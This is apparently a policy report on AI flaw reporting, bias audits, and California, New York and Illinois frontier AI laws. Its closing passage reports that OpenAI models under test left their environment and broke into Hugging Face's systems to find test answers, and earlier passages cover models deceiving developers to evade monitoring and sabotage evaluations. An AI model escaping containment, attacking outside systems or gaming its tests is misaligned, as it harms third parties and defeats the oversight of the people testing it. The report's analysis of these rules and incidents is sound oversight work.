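In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and several co-authors argued for a broad definition of flaws, not limited to security. Their proposals included standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. In June 2026, they and others presented FLARE-AI, an open-source system for standardising reports and passing them along the supply chain. They designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

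The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to and which questions come next. Researchers must complete only six fields but can complete up to 30.

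Larkfield's age gap would count as a hazard until applicants lost interviews because of it, and as an incident after that. In either case, the form would omit the questions about attackers. It has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society, which suits bias well because a small disadvantage for each applicant can add up to a large harm across a whole labour market.

The researcher can download the completed report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to several recipients at once. The system suggests recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases, based on the affected models and the type of flaw. Some have agreed to connect their own systems to it. McDonald and Bar Or could have used a system like this to notify every affected provider with one report.

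FLARE-AI has had only limited testing so far. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and noticed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues have left it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. FLARE-AI also does not format reports for regulators such as the AI Office. Its biggest limitation is that it can't make anyone act on the reports it delivers. Several providers ignored McDonald and Bar Or even after repeated messages, and a better form would probably not have changed that.

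### The UK code and the Cyber Resilience Act

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code of conduct that deals with threats such as corrupted training data and hidden instructions. Under its principle on securing infrastructure, organisations should have a vulnerability disclosure policy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The code lets each company decide how quickly to reply to reports and whether to pay for them.

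The UK government also offered its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The code identifies the standard as TS 104 223 and its implementation guide as TR 104 128. A standard gives customers specific requirements to put in a contract, but companies can ignore it unless a contract or a law requires them to follow it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and since 11 September 2026 it has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The table compares the Act's deadlines, as *Policy Pulse* describes them, with the British code.

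| | UK code | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Organisations that choose to follow it | Makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| What triggers a report | A researcher finds a flaw and uses the company's channel | An attacker exploits a vulnerability |
| Deadline | Set by the company | First report in 24 hours, assessment in 72 hours, then a 14-day final report |
| Recipient | The company | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team |

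Many AI systems probably fall outside the Act. It covers hardware and software products and any remote processing they need to work, so it probably covers a chatbot app on a phone and the servers behind it. It probably doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through a website, which is more like a service. It also excludes open-source models that developers release non-commercially, as well as medical devices and cars, which have their own EU rules. Neither the Act nor the British code covers bias unless it results from a security problem.

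Most reports from researchers would not start the Act's 24-hour clock, because a researcher's demonstration is not an attack. McDonald and Bar Or's report would not have started it even for a product the Act covers. Longpre and colleagues note that the Act also requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. That duty is more relevant to someone who has found a flaw before attackers have.

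For flaws that attackers are already using, the Act addresses one weakness of company channels. A single company might not see that other makers have the same problem, but officials can if several makers report it to ENISA. However, companies must tell a government body about flaws they have not yet fixed, and a leak could help other attackers. *Policy Pulse* reported that in late July 2026, about seven weeks before the duty began, ENISA had not yet opened the reporting platform or let companies test it.

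## Independent audits: New York City's hiring law and proposals for frontier developers

A flaw like Larkfield's age bias gets reported only if an outsider thinks to test for it, whereas an audit duty makes the company arrange the test. New York City has enforced such a duty for automated hiring tools since July 2023. It was the first place in the world to do so, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's experience is a useful guide to what can go wrong when Illinois begins requiring independent audits of large frontier developers in 2028.

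### How the city measures bias

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease the tools from vendors. Larkfield, the invented vendor, would have no duties under the law, though it could commission an audit for its customers to use.

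The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The tool therefore selects women at 70% of the rate for men. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

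The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require a ratio for age. Larkfield's model shortlists older applicants at 0.6 times the rate of younger ones, but a customer could still comply fully while publishing an audit that shows perfect ratios for sex and race.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79 against white men, the most successful group. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission. The exception makes statistical sense, but it means readers learn least from the audits about the smallest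 groups. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of ratios under this exception, mostly those of indigenous groups.

Several employers can also share one audit if each contributes its own data, though employers using the tool for the first time don't have to contribute any. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.70 pools its 200 candidates with those of a larger company, where the same tool selects 300 of 500 men and 290 of 500 women. In the combined data, the tool selects 360 of 600 men and 332 of 600 women, so the published ratio is 0.92. Both employers can post that figure, and a job seeker would have no way to discover the 0.70.

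### What an employer must do about a low ratio

The four-fifths criterion that Larkfield's model failed is a common rule of thumb in US employment discrimination cases. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look, so the tool with a ratio of 0.70 also fails. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.70 but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool unchanged. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result.

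Other discrimination laws still apply, which gives the employer a reason not to publish. A posted ratio of 0.70 could prompt a federal investigation or help a rejected candidate sue, and Local Law 144 offers no protection against either. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

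Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost much more. Some cost less than that maximum: iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case about hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. The city's potential fines are therefore large enough to matter, and silence is the safer choice mainly because an employer is unlikely to have to pay them.

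The independence rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors, and it leaves them to decide how much data they need for a statistically sound result.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

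These findings do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because many may not use such tools at all. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and two of those supplied audits that the students had missed. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to lower-paid work.

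Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The city's rules make this easy to claim because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

Suppose two employers use the same Larkfield model and both give its ranking a weight of 40%. The first divides the remaining 60% equally between an interview and a written test, so the ranking is the heaviest criterion and the employer needs an audit. The second gives the whole 60% to the interview, so that employer doesn't need an audit as long as the ranking is never used to overrule the interviewer.

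Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a hiring tool's output. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have received a bad audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The public can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. One employer posted an audit below a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

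The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with low ratios in two demographic areas before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. The auditors had seen the unpublished reports, so their accounts are good evidence that employers hide bad results, though not proof.

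Wright and colleagues recommend defining hiring tools by what they do, regardless of how much weight employers say they give them, and requiring employers to post audits in one public collection. They also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The first two changes would do the most to expose missing audits. A minimum ratio alone could make matters worse, because it would give employers with bad results another reason to claim that the law does not apply to them.

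The law has led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers who had done so even though the city was not enforcing the law, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used the tools for New York jobs. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because human recruiters assess them instead and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

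### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

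All 32 companies had published an audit, so both counts leave out employers that use a tool and post nothing, which are the most likely to be breaking the law.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers. But 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department also asks people for the tool's name and type, which a candidate would rarely know unless the employer had sent the required notice.

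Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then headed the department, told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Given these obstacles, the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Mayuga also said the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. The city's technology office could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but according to DLA Piper, the department did not consult it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

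The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If so, waiting for complaints is a choice about resources, which the city could reverse without a new law.

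The audit duty has changed little since 2023. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still listed the original requirements. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the audit law.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now heads the department. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine had outlined an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing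 existing laws. But the department is also pursuing cases about pricing and subscriptions, which will compete with bias audits for staff.

### What an auditor would examine at a frontier developer

A New York bias audit applies one formula to one kind of tool. The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would give auditors of frontier developers a much larger job, covering four categories of risk:

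- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that makes harmful errors or pursues the wrong goal;
- theft of models or user data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Bias is not a separate category. For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

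The auditor would examine the whole company, including its software, computing hardware and decision-making, because a model can cause harm without going on sale. An audit limited to released products could miss events like the break-ins during testing that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

Since audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

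| Level | What the auditor's conclusion rests on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less trust in company statements, and a broader view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
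| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose Halden, the invented model provider, claims that its filters stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might test the filters on a version that Halden supplies, and take Halden's word that customers get the same one. For AAL-2, the auditor might also read Halden's internal test results and interview the staff who approved the release. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that Halden is not hiding anything important, such as a more capable model that its own engineers use without filters. Records of how Halden allocates its computing power might reveal an undisclosed model, but nobody can yet do this kind of check reliably enough for AAL-4.

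Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. This could include a model's internal workings, details of its training, records of computing use and management decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company might show some documents only to certain members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. This would help only if the auditor could check the summaries, because the company could otherwise influence the audit through the system that writes them.

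New York City accepts an audit for a year, and its rules don't cover updates to the tool during that year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

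Their conditions for independence are also stricter than the city's. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before taking up the new role. Auditors would choose their own measures, and a company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.

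Brundage and colleagues also want a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the US. The Comptroller's review is a good argument for this, because audits with apparent defects stayed on employers' websites, and the city department that was supposed to check them missed nearly all of the defects.

The proposal's two highest levels do not exist yet, and few auditors are qualified even for the lower ones. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from it, although not every co-author endorses every claim. Adoption would depend heavily on incentives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems and require developers that sell to them to carry insurance for AI risks.

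### What an audit card would disclose

Even a good audit or evaluation is hard to interpret if readers don't know how it was done. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of this context, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. It would cover six things:

1. who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
2. what they evaluated, and which changes would make the results out of date;
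3. how they did it and how to interpret the scores;
4. what access, time, computing power and funding they had;
5. how the company chose them and who paid them;
6. whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections.

Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They could redact confidential details.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each point. Among the six listed items, the reports scored highest on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, and how they had tested it, averaging 1.15. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, with only seven reports giving any information, and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, with only three giving any.

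Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, where it matters less who paid the evaluators. But the reports by METR, Apollo and government institutes, where this matters a great deal, also scored zero on selection and payment.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation. A report could earn full marks on review if it disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. That is reasonable for a disclosure form, but a complete audit card could still describe a very weak evaluation. Readers could, however, see the weakness. For example, an audit card for a pooled New York audit might show that the vendor chose the auditor and supplied all the data.

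### The OpenAI dismissals and METR

An outside evaluator's access depends partly on what a company's employees feel free to tell the evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

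The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

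It is unclear from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff tell an evaluator, such as protecting customers' data or details of its security, and an employee could break such a rule while sincerely trying to help. But on either account, OpenAI decided what its staff could share with METR and how, and METR has no legal power to demand more.

Nine months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. The EU code requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access in many cases, but it too leaves most of the details to the company.

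An audit card could disclose the terms of an evaluator's access, but not what a nervous employee withheld. A written agreement on which documents an evaluator may see and which questions staff may answer would address such withholding more directly. Employees would be less unsure about what they may share, and a company that objected to a conversation would have to identify which term the conversation broke.

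## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has allowed the state to penalise large developers that break their own published safety rules, a power that outside evaluators lack. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a core template. New York adopted it late, when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the state's own bill with nearly the exact wording of California's SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

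### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject and must comply with what it wrote. The law contains no safety standard of its own. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

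Halden, the invented model provider, can show how this works under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

1. **Halden makes a promise.** In its framework, it commits to having an outsider test its cyberattack filters before it releases any model above a certain threshold. The law did not require this particular commitment.
2. **It breaks the promise.** Halden is behind schedule and releases such a model without the test. It has now violated the law, even if the filters work and nobody is harmed.
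3. **It misleads the public.** In the report that must accompany the release, Halden claims that the test took place. A materially false statement about compliance is a further violation. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception does not cover the missing test itself.
4. **The state sues.** Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one.

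Halden could have avoided this by rewriting the promise before the release. It would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't have needed officials' approval, and the law doesn't prevent a company from lowering its own standards.

Specific promises are therefore riskier than vague ones. If Halden had written that it would "consider outside testing where appropriate", the Attorney General would have had little to enforce. The company's lawyer would have good reason to delete any commitment the law does not require.

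For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. A developer that would lose more than $1 million by delaying a release therefore has little financial reason to keep an expensive promise, and not much reason to delete it either. Bad publicity and other lawsuits probably matter more. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that California's false advertising law may also apply to what developers publish.

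Some companies now keep their legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Separate documents may simply make it easier to comply with several laws, but they could also let a company keep its more ambitious promises in a document it considers non-binding. A court might not accept the distinction, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and both of OpenAI's documents could fit that description.

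### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The California committee had proposed a threshold of $100 million.

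Only large developers must have a safety framework. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk posed by models they use internally.

Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a very powerful model with investors' money would break the law by hiding an incident, but it would not risk those fines.

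The three laws do very little for outsiders who find a flaw. Developers must give people a way to contact them but have no deadline for replying, and the laws contain no safe harbour for researchers.

### Critical safety incidents

Developers have to notify the state only of a "critical safety incident". The definition in SB 53, which New York and Illinois adopted almost word for word, has four categories:

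- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if someone is injured or killed as a result;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a "loss of control" of a frontier model that injures or kills someone;
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

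A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

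Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered all unauthorised access to model weights. The final text does not require a company to report the theft of its best model, even by a foreign intelligence service, unless someone is injured or killed.

The definition also excludes the hospital attack in the earlier EU example, in which an intruder used Halden's model to copy patient records. Halden had to send the AI Office a first report within five days, but it would not have to report the attack to these states, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

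Bias falls outside all four categories. If 100,000 older applicants lost interviews because of Larkfield's hiring model, the harm would be large, but it would involve no injury, loss of control or deception of the developer. The required frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, so a frontier developer could comply fully without testing its models for bias.

### Deadlines, recipients and fines

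The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the act's reporting rules, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
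| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
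| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The laws differ in when the reporting period starts as well as in how long it lasts. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Halden's staff find logs suggesting that the company lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result, and that they confirm this on 20 March. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California it would be due by 16 March if Halden "discovered" the incident when it found the logs, but Halden could argue that it discovered it only on 20 March and had until 4 April.

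The public can also report incidents, but officials are required to review only developers' reports. All three states exempt these reports from public records laws and plan to release only anonymised totals, so a customer may never learn which company had an incident.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A company must file a statement naming its major owners and contacts before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has already opened registration. New York City's hiring law has no such register, which is one reason the public can't tell which employers are avoiding their duty to audit.

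### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

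If an employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. SB 315 has similar protections but lacks this rule about proof. Employees in New York must rely on other laws.

SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among its recipients. An employee who took a concern to METR instead of the Attorney General would probably have to rely on another law or a contract for protection, which makes the written agreements on evaluators' access more important.

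### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the first of the three laws to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California, the Assembly committee proposed annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from AI companies (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026).

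From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks, public reports and truthful statements. SB 315's requirement to have a framework starts on the same day. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

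The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the audit was done. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under New York City's law, an employer whose tool does badly in an audit can keep the results private and claim that the tool falls outside the rules. A registered AI developer would find this much harder to do, and it can be fined up to $1 million the first time it fails to have an audit.

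The main weakness is that an auditor judges the developer largely against the developer's own framework. If Halden had promised only to consider outside testing, an auditor could find that it complied in full even if no outsider had tested anything. SB 315 also doesn't create a body to accredit or supervise auditors, or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues wanted a supervisory body, and without one a lenient auditor could keep its clients for years.

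### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, made what may be the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

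According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released a model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a High rating in cybersecurity was not enough to require the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said in the system card that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company concluded that the model did not meet this second condition. The Midas Project reads the framework as setting only the first condition, which the model met.

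Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems right as a matter of good practice, because a reader can't rely on a promise if the company explains an important condition only in the product announcement. But a court would have to decide what the original words meant, and OpenAI's later explanation would not settle that.

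OpenAI's reading also depends on its finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research found that the model was better than its predecessor at sabotaging AI research, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 against 0.66, but Apollo's tasks were short and explicitly instructed the model to carry out sabotage.

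OpenAI took precautions for cybersecurity because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, the safeguards might have been necessary even on its own reading. Nolan's account does not suggest that the framework required this, but the difference is hard to justify when the tests for autonomy are less certain than those for cybersecurity.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts brought up the missing safeguards again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. The Midas Project's February claim had still led to no publicly announced finding when the group made new allegations in September.

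### The missing risk tiers

The September allegations concern OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then assigns each risk a tier from one to three, and each tier requires particular safeguards. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

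OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices align with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

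This allegation is easier to judge than the one from February because it does not depend on how autonomous a model is. Either OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out of its public reports, or it did not assign them. SB 53 requires those reports to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have departed from its own framework. It might argue that the Preparedness assessments serve the same purpose, but that argument would be weak for loss of control if the assessments do not cover that risk.

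Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in February that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company need only adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it. Both allegations show why even these requirements can be difficult to enforce. The penalty is also uncertain, because SB 53 does not specify whether three releases without tiers would count as one violation, three, or one for each missing tier. At the maximum fine of $1 million per violation, OpenAI would owe $3 million for three violations and $12 million for twelve.

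OpenAI has itself asked for more than disclosure. In August it argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Congress tried and failed to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, according to Kumayama and colleagues. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal a state law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). By early December 2026, no federal measure had displaced any of the three laws.

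The states have prepared for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable independent audits. These conditions would not bind Congress, which could override the state laws without replacing them. Developers' frameworks would then be voluntary again in the US, although the largest companies would still have duties in the EU.

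## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: which rules required a report

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI told the public within days of learning about the attack, but no binding rule clearly required it to tell anyone.

### The breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safety filters switched off, when they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face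 to find the test answers.

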